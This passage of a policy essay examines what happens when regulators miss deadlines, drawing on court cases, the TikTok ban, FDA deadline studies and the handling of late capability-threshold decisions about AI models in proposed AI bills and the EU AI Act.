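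A limit on extra time would not by itself put a chemical on the market, because the company would still have to wait for the EPA's finding. It might also lead to more restrictions, since the EPA must issue an order if it reaches the deadline without enough evidence.

The EPA currently considers every use of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would also limit foreseen uses to those that are "more likely than not" to occur. Staff would have fewer uses to assess, which could speed up reviews without any change to the deadline or the default. But the EPA could then clear a chemical without examining a dangerous use that had, say, a 40 percent chance of happening.

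A Senate committee released a narrower draft in February, aimed mainly at new chemicals. It would extend the EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). It would also define the terms that govern a risk evaluation more clearly, according to the committee's summary. Unlike a stricter deadline, better guidance and steady funding would address causes of delay that both the EPA and GAO have identified.

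Neither committee had formally introduced its draft by the end of June, and Congress postponed the issue as the midterm elections approached. Aidala (2026) reports in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Democrats then won both chambers in November. The House draft is therefore unlikely to pass in its present form, but the new Congress will still have to decide how to fund the reviews.

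## After the deadline: courts, late decisions and non-enforcement

When a law sets a deadline but no default outcome for missing it, a lawsuit is the main way to make an American agency decide. A manufacturer whose chemical has waited years for a finding can sue the EPA, though its case will be weak if it agreed to suspend the deadline. In the 90-day example, a developer that can't deploy until the regulator decides might sue on day 91 because it is losing sales. If the law lets the developer deploy during the review, people who think the model is dangerous have a reason to sue instead.

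### What a court can order

Either plaintiff would probably rely on section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies work. That section requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to stop off-road vehicles from damaging public land in Utah. The bureau had a duty to keep some of that land fit to become protected wilderness. Almost five years later, the justices unanimously rejected the claims. Justice Scalia wrote that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and that a general duty to protect land leaves the agency to choose how.

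A threshold decision would easily pass this test, because one of Scalia's examples of a failure to act is failing to "take some decision by a statutory deadline". A vaguer duty, such as keeping frontier models under review, probably would not pass. Even for a threshold decision, the court could order the regulator to decide but could not tell it what to decide. According to Sylvester, this limit predates the 1946 Act. In 1943, for example, a federal court made the wartime price administrator answer overdue petitions from the grocery chain Safeway, but let him decide what the answer would be.

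Plaintiffs also need standing, which generally means a concrete injury of their own. Lost sales would give the developer standing. Federal courts usually won't hear a case from someone who fears that a model will help terrorists, because everyone else shares that fear. Sylvester acknowledges the same problem with her opening example, a 2005 law on secure identity cards. The government was supposed to start enforcing it at airports in 2008 but postponed enforcement until May 2025. Section 706(1) is therefore more useful to a developer waiting for clearance than to a member of the public waiting for a restriction.

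### Courts that weigh the delay and courts that don't

Courts do not always order a regulator to act when it misses a deadline. To decide, the D.C. Circuit weighs six factors that it set out in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. Most federal courts use this test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014).

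| TRAC factor | How it might apply to a late threshold decision |
|---|---|
| The time taken must follow a "rule of reason" | The regulator needs a sensible explanation for the delay |
| A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable | Missing the 90 days counts against the regulator but doesn't settle the case |
| Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake | This helps a plaintiff who fears the model more than a developer losing sales |
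| Speeding up one matter may hold up others that are as important or more so | The regulator can point to other models in its queue |
| The court considers whom the delay harms, and how badly | The harm may be lost revenue or public exposure to a dangerous model |
| The court need not find an improper motive | An honest but understaffed regulator can still lose |

Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, lost on the fourth factor in 1991. The FDA was missing its 180-day deadline to decide on each generic drug application. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency was breaking the law and that Congress had wanted a faster track for these drugs, but it refused to order a decision because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other companies back. A developer suing an overloaded AI regulator could lose for the same reason.

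The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, took the opposite view in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999). The Interior Department had missed a deadline to designate protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish, and blamed a lack of money. The court held that when an agency misses a fixed deadline, "neither the agency nor the court has any discretion", so the court must order it to act. The department could raise its lack of money only if someone later asked the court to punish it for disobeying the order.

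The Fourth and Ninth Circuits have adopted the Tenth Circuit's rule, although Wu calls it an outlier. The outcome can therefore depend on which court hears the case, and many statutes allow challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. A legislature that wants the strict rule can put it in the statute, for example by requiring the court to order a threshold decision within 30 days.

### How long a lawsuit takes

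Even under the strict rule, the minnow's defenders waited years. They sued in 1997, and the department designated the habitat in July 1999, after the Tenth Circuit's ruling. The next year, another court struck down that designation because the department had not prepared a full environmental study. The department issued a replacement in February 2003, about six years after the 1997 lawsuit began.

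In 2011, Congress ordered the FDA to issue food-safety rules, with several due the following year. Two advocacy groups sued in California in August 2012, and in April 2013 a judge ruled that the FDA had broken the law by missing its deadlines. Open Casebook's *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* notes that the judge then told the two sides to work out a timetable. A settlement set new deadlines across 2015 and 2016, and the FDA issued the last of the seven main rules in May 2016. The casebook says the usual remedy for a missed deadline is another deadline, which is "better than nothing" but hardly sufficient.

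Deciding on one AI model should take less time than writing a set of national rules. But even the eight months between the food-safety lawsuit and the first ruling would be long for AI. On the trend METR has measured, the time horizon of leading models would more than triple over that period. The developer might have replaced the model before the regulator obeyed the order.

### Should courts do the work of hammers?

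Sylvester argues that all courts should adopt the Tenth Circuit's rule, and that this would be better than writing more hammers. Section 706(1) covers both action "unlawfully withheld" and action "unreasonably delayed", and she thinks the TRAC test wrongly treats them as one. In her view, an agency that misses a date set by Congress is withholding action unlawfully, and a judge who weighs other priorities is overriding Congress. She expects the strict rule to appeal to people who distrust agencies, because it makes agencies follow Congress's instructions. She thinks supporters of strong agencies should like it too, because the public gets nothing from an agency's expertise until the agency acts.

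She sees hammers as riskier. Congress delegates technical questions because it lacks the expertise to answer them, so it may write a bad default that takes effect when an agency is late through no fault of its own. The agency may also rush out a poor rule to avoid the default, and legislators may never agree on what the default should say. Lipton favours hammers because they discourage companies from fighting a rule in court.

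The hazardous-waste rule of May 1990 supports Sylvester's worry about rushed work. A strict court order could also cause this problem, because the agency would again face a date it might not be able to meet. Sylvester cites two legal scholars, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who argue that missing an unrealistic deadline may be lawful. The force of a court order also depends on the penalty for ignoring it, which courts seldom impose. Wu cites research that found only four instances in which judges briefly jailed federal officials.

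Her objection to crude defaults is also weaker for a threshold decision than for a general rule, because Congress would only have to say whether existing restrictions apply to a particular model until the regulator decides, not write technical standards for it. A court order comes months later and does not settle whether the developer may sell the model in the meantime. A legislature can use both remedies by setting a default that takes effect on day 91 and requiring courts to order a decision if anyone affected asks.

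### Treating silence as a refusal

Deemed refusal lets an applicant go to court sooner and argue for the decision it wanted. Under section 706(1), the applicant has to argue about the delay, and if it wins, the case goes back to the agency that was late.

Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, someone hit by a postal van must first claim compensation from the Postal Service. If the agency has not settled or rejected the claim within six months, the claimant may treat the delay as a final denial and sue. A federal judge then decides the claim from scratch, regardless of why the agency was slow.

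Planning law in England works in a similar way. A local council normally has eight weeks to decide on an application to build, or 13 weeks for a major development. If it is late, the applicant can appeal to the national government, whose planning inspector decides the application as if it had been submitted there first. Appeals can also be slow, so many applicants prefer to give the council more time.

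A deemed refusal helps an applicant less if the court cannot make the decision itself. When someone asks an EU institution for documents and it does not answer a second request in time, the law treats its silence as a refusal. The EU's General Court can annul that refusal but cannot order the institution to release the documents. The institution can also issue a written refusal while the case is under way, and the applicant then has to challenge the written refusal instead.

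An AI law would therefore need an appeal body that can make a threshold decision and has access to the model and the people to test it. An ordinary court would have little to review after a deemed refusal because the regulator would have given no reasons, much as the judges in the Verizon case had no FCC decision to review. The law would also have to specify who can appeal, since a developer would have no reason to do so if the regulator's silence left its model on sale. A legislature could let outsiders request a finding that a model is above the threshold, and treat silence on their request as a refusal too.

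### Whether a late decision counts

If the regulator finds on day 200 that the model is above the threshold, the developer might argue that the regulator's power ended on day 90.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). The Labor Department wanted a county in Washington state to repay federal job-training money it had allegedly misspent. The law said the department "shall" decide such cases within 120 days, and the department missed that deadline. The Court let it continue, partly because the public would otherwise lose money through its officials' slowness. People harmed by the delay could also seek a milder remedy by suing to make the department decide.

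The Court went further in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003). Congress had given the Social Security Commissioner until 1 October 1993 to assign each retired miner in a benefits scheme to a coal company, which would pay for the miner's benefits. The Commissioner made about 10,000 assignments after that date (Schmitter 2013, *Going Back in Time*). The companies argued that the late assignments were void, but the Court upheld them because Congress had not specified a penalty for lateness. Justice Scalia dissented.

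These cases settle the matter only where the statute doesn't specify what happens when the deadline passes. If the law clears the model on day 91, the developer can argue that Congress specified a consequence and that a later restriction has no effect, like a state's late refusal under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A law with automatic clearance therefore has to specify whether the regulator can still restrict the model afterwards. If the law instead restricts the model on day 91, it should expressly allow the regulator to clear it later, or a safe model could stay restricted.

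A late finding might also apply retroactively. The EPA missed a 2008 deadline for new renewable-fuel rules. When the rules took effect in July 2010, the agency applied them to the whole of that year, so refiners had new obligations for fuel they had already sold. The D.C. Circuit allowed this, although the Supreme Court generally requires Congress to authorize retroactive rules explicitly. Schmitter found that courts had given little guidance on when an agency that misses a deadline may apply its rules retroactively.

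A finding on day 200 that an AI model is above the threshold could expose its developer to penalties for sales made between days 91 and 199. That would discourage developers from releasing models they suspect are above the threshold, but it would be harsh on developers that could not have known. If the law lets developers deploy while they wait, applying a late finding only to future use would be fairer, unless the developer hid evidence.

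### A ban that the government declined to enforce

A default that automatically restricts a model avoids most of these lawsuits, but someone still has to enforce it. The US law against TikTok, for example, went unenforced after it took effect.

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024 because it feared that China could use the app to spy on Americans or influence them. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business. If ByteDance did not sell in time, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or maintain the app. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025 without any further agency finding, two days after the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

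A company that broke the TikTok ban faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed the app as a result. Brookings, a think tank, puts the number of American users at 170 million, so the maximum was about $850 billion. Brookings describes the penalties as an attempt to rely less on the executive branch, because companies facing them would cut off TikTok themselves.

Apple and Google at first removed TikTok from their stores, and the app went offline for 14 hours, according to ABC30's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). Service returned after Donald Trump, who was due to become president the next day, promised to delay the ban. Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores until 13 February. Geek News Central (2025) mentions reports that they were worried about liability.

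The TikTok law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place (Net Influencer). Trump instead issued orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. The fifth order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists the earlier ones.

| Date of order | Enforcement delayed until |
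|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

These orders did not change the law, so the companies could still have faced penalties later. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, long enough for a future administration to sue. The Justice Department tried to remove that risk with letters to at least ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It told Google that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims for the period of the delays, and that only the Attorney General could enforce the law. A writer at Lawfare, a national-security law site, considers such promises legally doubtful and risky for the companies to rely on.

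ByteDance eventually sold most of TikTok's American business in a deal that closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay expired, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together took 45 percent of the new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. By July, government lawyers had decided that officials could use TikTok on government devices again, according to Techdirt's scornful article *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

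Critics dispute whether the sale satisfied the law, which forbids any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business. They say that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and runs e-commerce and marketing. The threat of a ban may well have helped bring about a sale. But the app remained available for a year after the deadline Congress set, and the president who chose not to enforce the ban also judged whether the sale was good enough.

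### Why non-enforcement is hard to challenge

Courts are even more reluctant to review a decision not to enforce a law than a missed deadline. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such decisions, because an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources.

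The Congressional Research Service describes two possible exceptions. A court may step in if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties, but there are few cases on what that means. A court may also step in if the statute says when the agency must enforce. In a 1975 case, the Supreme Court allowed review under a union-election law that required the Labor Secretary to investigate each complaint, and to sue if there was probable cause that someone had broken the law. A statute that says only that an agency "shall enforce" it is generally not enough.

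Under the TikTok law, the Attorney General "shall conduct investigations" into possible violations. The Justice Department took no public steps to investigate, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). On 5 March 2026, two software engineers asked the D.C. Circuit to order the investigations and declare the delays and the sale unlawful. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and say the government's conduct cost them money. Later, a former ByteDance employee who had lost his job joined them.

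The government replied that the plaintiffs had sued too late and lacked standing, since shareholders generally cannot sue over harm to their company. In July the court left that question to the judges who will hear the full case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* showed no ruling by mid-November, more than eight months after the suit began. Even if the plaintiffs win, an order to investigate would not necessarily lead to a penalty.

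### Who else could enforce a ban

A legislature can give other people the power to enforce a ban. The hazardous-waste law behind the 1984 hammers allows "any person" to sue a company that violates it, unless the government is already pursuing the violation in court. The judge can order the company to stop and to pay penalties to the Treasury. Under a law like that, the Attorney General's promise to Google would not have prevented others from suing the company.

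Private lawsuits can be a good way to enforce an automatic restriction because the facts can be simple. The plaintiff has to show that the deadline passed, the regulator made no decision and the developer is selling the model. The judge doesn't have to assess the model's capabilities, though the parties may still argue over when the clock started. Standing is harder to establish, because people worried about a future catastrophe may lack the concrete injury that neighbours of a leaking landfill have. A rival developer that obeyed the law and lost customers would have a better chance, and the law could also let state attorneys general sue.

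Duties on other companies can also help. The TikTok ban worked for a few hours because a small number of large, cautious companies controlled access to the app. An AI law could forbid cloud providers from hosting a restricted model and app stores from offering it. But the companies covered by the TikTok ban owed penalties only to the federal government, so they had less to fear once it promised not to collect them. If customers or states could also sue, such companies would have more reason to keep obeying a ban. These duties would do little to restrict access to a model whose weights are already public.

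## How deadlines change the decisions that regulators make

A deadline can make a decision worse even when the regulator meets the deadline. The EPA issued its May 1990 hazardous-waste rule on time, and a court later struck down part of it, but one rule isn't enough to tell whether the deadline was the cause. Drug reviews provide better evidence because the FDA has approved hundreds of new drugs under deadlines and keeps records of safety problems that appear later.

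### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90% of its reviews by a deadline. Priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, had a deadline of six months, and the rest had 12 months, shortened to ten after 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average stayed above the deadline partly because the FDA also meets its target when it sends an application back for more work, and the drug then needs another review.

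No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, and a drug stays off the market while its review is overdue. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets too often.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

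The FDA said Carpenter's data contained errors and posted its own list of drugs and dates. It included the painkiller Bextra, which the agency approved exactly ten months after receiving the application and which left the market in 2005. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected rates were 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

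Most of the gap remained after the correction, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings could change the result considerably.

### The reanalyses

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the deadline existed, the chance had been lower in the sixth month than in either of the other two.

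Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month of review when the deadline was 12 months, and approvals in the tenth month jumped when the deadline became 10 months. That shift is hard to explain except by the change in deadline.

A further analysis covered the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and accounted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts.

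FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data still had clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious explanations. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Two studies from 2017 also disagree about whether drugs approved near the deadline have more safety problems later. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that how close to the deadline the agency approved a drug did not predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. But Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 in *Postmarket Safety Events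 Among Novel Therapeutics*, and found that those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events of the other drugs.

The two studies counted different things. Schick and colleagues counted only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues included biological drugs and also counted the FDA's safety announcements, which are usually less serious than withdrawals and made up almost half of their 123 events.

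Deadlines and safety problems could also be linked without any rushing. Reviewers with doubts about a drug tend to use all the time available, so riskier drugs may reach the deadline anyway. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as drugs with longer reviews, which fits the idea that easy cases finish early. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on recorded traits.

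The evidence for bunching is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harms patients. Some harm seems likely, since an independent team also found it in a partly different set of drugs, but the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is probably too high. Even if the deadlines harmed some patients, they were not necessarily a mistake, because patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner.

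### Rushing without a formal deadline

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush at times of year when no official deadline fell. December had 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in a combined sample from Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials were finishing pending work before a break.

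Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate is less certain when the comparison is limited to drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The effect was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

This study better addresses the possibility that the last drugs were harder to judge. December's drugs were no more novel than the others. The drugs that regulators approved in December had more adverse effects than the rest, but American drugs that should have come due in December did not, so companies do not seem to have been timing risky applications for a busy month.

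Cohen and colleagues also argue that officials in a hurry approve drugs they could reject because approvals are easy to count and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patient groups complain about rejections at once, but the harm from a bad approval takes much longer to appear. In Downing and colleagues' data, the first safety event typically came more than four years after approval.

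### Faster rules with less public comment

Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* compares rules from agencies across the US government that had deadlines with the majority that didn't. Agencies facing a deadline acted only modestly faster, and they were more likely to issue a rule without first inviting public comment. American law allows this when an agency has "good cause". Agencies sometimes cite an approaching deadline as good cause, but courts often reject that argument.

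Congress chooses which rules get deadlines, which weakens the comparison. If it tends to choose urgent ones, agencies might have moved faster and skipped public comment even without a deadline. The study also measured only speed and procedure, so it can't show whether the rules themselves were worse. Still, public comment lets outsiders point out mistakes before a rule becomes law, and an agency that skips it to save a few weeks may have to defend the rule in court for years.

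### How a deadline changes a decision

Decisions start to bunch up before deadlines when a reviewer with several open cases turns to the one due next. Early in the review, there is time to ask the company another question. In the last two weeks, asking could mean missing the deadline, so the reviewer is more likely to settle for the evidence already in the file. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is obvious and can quickly cost an agency money, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and slow to appear.

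The extra hours usually come from cases with no deadline or a deadline that has already passed. Congress partly intends this. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) notes that Congress uses deadlines to influence what agencies work on. The EPA finished its hazardous-waste rules on the days when a full ban was due to take effect, but missed the deadline for newly identified wastes by years. Once the FDA misses its deadline for a drug, that drug no longer counts towards the annual target, so reviewers have less reason to hurry. That may explain part of the steep fall in approvals after the sixth month. The rest probably reflects applications that the FDA had sent back to the company.

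A rushed agency also tends to cut back on the last steps of a review. For a drug, those steps include getting advice from outside experts and wording the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines led them to rush the labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines began. They had weaker evidence that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline got the least outside advice, because only one of their two models showed it clearly. For a threshold decision, the last steps would probably be outside review of the tests and writing the reasons for the decision, which a court would need on appeal.

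An agency can also meet a deadline by refusing an application or asking for more data, as permitting offices do when a missed deadline would mean automatic approval. The drug studies provide little evidence about this because they include only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company and risks the FDA's reputation much less than a bad approval would.

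### What an automatic outcome would add

No study has compared these effects under automatic restriction and automatic clearance, so the differences in this table are inferences.

| Effect | Automatic restriction | Automatic clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Strong if developers press for a decision; mostly hurried clearances | Strong if the regulator loses its power at the deadline; mostly hurried restrictions |
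| Diverted effort | Goes to the developers that complain most | Probably stronger; goes to the models that look most dangerous |
| Thinner reasons | A weak clearance may go unchallenged, because the developer is satisfied | A weak restriction may fail on appeal, and a clearance by default has no reasons at all |
| Refusals and requests for data | Weak, because silence already restricts the model | Strong, because either one can stop a clearance |

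The pattern arises because a default gives the regulator one of the two answers without any work. If a missed deadline restricts a model, a regulator that wants to restrict it can let the deadline pass. It has to write only clearances in a hurry, so its rushed mistakes would tend to let dangerous models through. If a missed deadline clears a model, the regulator has to rush its restrictions instead, and more of the mistakes would keep safe models off the market. Automatic clearance would also release some dangerous models that nobody had finished testing.

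The FDA is closer to the restriction side of the table, because a drug can't go on sale until the agency approves it. Its example suggests that rushed decisions can do harm even when restriction is automatic. The EPA's 1990 rule is another example, because the agency conceded on dilution when a ban was about to take effect.

The strength of these effects would depend on what the regulator can do after the deadline. As with mergers, a regulator that can still act later has less reason to restrict a model just to meet the deadline. If the regulator can clear a restricted model as soon as the tests are finished, the developer also has less reason to demand an answer by day 90.

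### Why AI evaluations may differ

Most of this evidence comes from deadlines with no automatic outcome. FDA officials who ran late faced budget trouble and complaints from patients, but the drug was not automatically approved or banned. An automatic outcome could add to the pressure on officials, or reduce it if they were content to let the default take effect. The size of the effect at the FDA is therefore a poor guide to the effect under an AI law.

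Drug reviewers also have established methods for judging whether a trial is good and which results should worry them. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for most dangerous capabilities. A drug company has usually tested its drug on people for years before it applies, and its application can run to 100,000 pages.

A rushed decision on an AI model could be less harmful than a rushed drug approval, because another month of unreliable tests might not improve the answer. But it could also be more dangerous. When the methods are new, evaluators need time to find out whether a model did badly because it lacked an ability or because they tested it poorly. A regulator that used its last two weeks to write up a low score would lose the chance to check.

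An AI regulator would also find it harder to learn whether its deadline was causing mistakes. Researchers still disagree about whether the FDA's deadlines do, even after studying more than 200 drugs at a time with safety reports from many patients. A regulator that decided on 20 models a year would need more than ten years to review that many, and its methods would change long before then. If it wrongly restricted a model, people might never find out, because they would never see that the model was harmless without the restriction.

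Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could put drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" and review them again before they go on sale, a remedy that doesn't require waiting for the statistics. An AI regulator could have a second team recheck every clearance issued in the last week before a deadline. The law would have to keep the model off the market during the recheck, or at least let the regulator reverse the clearance. Otherwise, the second team might find a mistake after the developer had published the weights.

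## What AI laws and bills do when the decision is late

Most AI laws and bills don't require anyone to decide by a fixed date whether a system has crossed a capability threshold. They rely instead on notices, access for government testers, or emergency powers. Each one still produces some result when officials are late, even if the text doesn't state it. Finding that result means working out who decides, how long they have, whether the developer may deploy in the meantime, and what follows if the official does nothing.

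The closest match to the 90-day example is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, introduced with four colleagues. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory (summarized in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*). Two more bills followed in July 2026. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to new models, and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency.

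The table also includes the EU's AI Act, the SANDBOX Act (a 2025 bill by Senator Ted Cruz), and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The EU law is the only one that currently binds developers. None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Law, order or bill | Who decides | Time allowed | May the developer deploy meanwhile? | If officials do nothing |
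|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance Act (expired) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | 90 days, if a review begins | Yes, after testing the model and giving notice | No ban |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department runs the tests | None stated for a test | Only if it complies with the testing programme | No stated effect |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Nobody; the NSA gets access | 21 days before release | No, for 21 days | The developer may release |
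| FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days to replace a provisional order | Yes, unless an order forbids it | The order lapses |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | Yes | Nothing changes |
| EU AI Act (models above 10²⁵ operations) | The European Commission | None stated | Yes, while meeting extra duties | The duties continue |
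| SANDBOX Act (waivers of existing rules) | The agency responsible for the rule | 90 days | Only under the existing rule | Counts in favour of the waiver |

### A 90-day review that nobody has to start

Romney's bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and nuclear technology. The developer would test its own model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation designed by the office, then notify the Under Secretary and hand over the results.

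At that point the Under Secretary "may initiate a review". A review must end within 90 days after the office accepts the notice. The Under Secretary can prohibit deployment only after finding in a review that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

Section 8(d) requires anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered model to evaluate it and send the Under Secretary a notice with the results, but does not require them to wait for an answer. Section 9(a) forbids deployment only of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A developer could therefore release a model the day after sending its notice. If the Under Secretary had made no finding by day 91, the model would stay on sale, although the developer would hold no permit.

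Section 8(e) of the bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the developer's duties by regulation. A Secretary might have used it to require notice 90 days before deployment, which would have created a waiting period. But the developer could still have released the model on day 91 unless the Under Secretary had prohibited it. Whether the office would examine models before or after the public could use them therefore depended on a regulation that the Secretary didn't have to issue.

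The bill also has no rule on whether a ban issued on day 120 would be valid. It probably would be, because the Supreme Court lets agencies act after a deadline if Congress set no penalty for missing it. A developer could still argue that the power to ban depends on a review under subsection (d), and that a review lasting more than 90 days doesn't qualify.

Missing a shorter deadline in the same bill is riskier for the office. The Under Secretary must tell the developer about the finding within five days of finishing the review, and the bill makes that notice a condition of the power to prohibit. An office that finished its review on day 60 but took six days to send the notice might lose its ban, while one that took 200 days to reach a finding and sent it the next morning might keep it.

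Once the Under Secretary has banned a model, delay hurts the developer. The developer can ask the office for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day deadline. The bill doesn't say what happens if either deadline is missed, so the ban would continue, even if the developer had corrected the model. Before a model is examined, though, delay could leave it on the market.

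A lawsuit would help only the developer with the banned model. The Under Secretary "may" review a new model but does not have to, so a court could not order the office to begin. The Supreme Court rejected the claims about off-road vehicles in Utah for the same reason. The second review, of the banned model, is mandatory, and lost sales would give the developer standing to sue.

The scheme also depended on rules that might have been late. The office would have had a year from enactment to design the evaluation and a year to issue regulations. Until the evaluation existed, no developer could have run the test that section 8(d) requires. The bill leaves unclear whether developers could release untested models in that period or had to hold them back, though it sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Romney's bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

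### Compulsory tests with no end date

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer to making developers wait. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to launch a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to LegisLetter, nobody could deploy such a model in interstate or foreign commerce unless the developer complied with the programme's rules on taking part. Releasing a model as open source would count as deployment. The penalty for violations would be $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

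The condition for deployment is compliance, not passing a test. LegisLetter lists no time limit for testing a model and no consequence if a test is late, so the effect of a delay depends on what counts as compliance. If a developer complies by giving the department whatever it asks for, the developer can release the model while the tests continue, however long they take. If compliance requires finished tests, the department could keep a model off the market for years by leaving it in a queue, as the EPA has done with new chemicals.

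With $1 million a day at stake, a cautious developer would probably ask the department to confirm in writing that the developer had complied. Waiting for that letter would be much like waiting for an approval. The department could also avoid responsibility for the delay, because it would never have refused anything.

The launch date raises a similar problem. If the department missed its 90-day deadline, developers would have no programme to join. On a strict reading, nobody could deploy a covered model until the programme opened. On a lenient reading, the ban would not apply until then, so the department could keep it from taking effect by not launching the programme. The sponsors could remove this doubt by adding a start date for the ban and a basic test for developers to use until the programme opens.

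### Access without a decision

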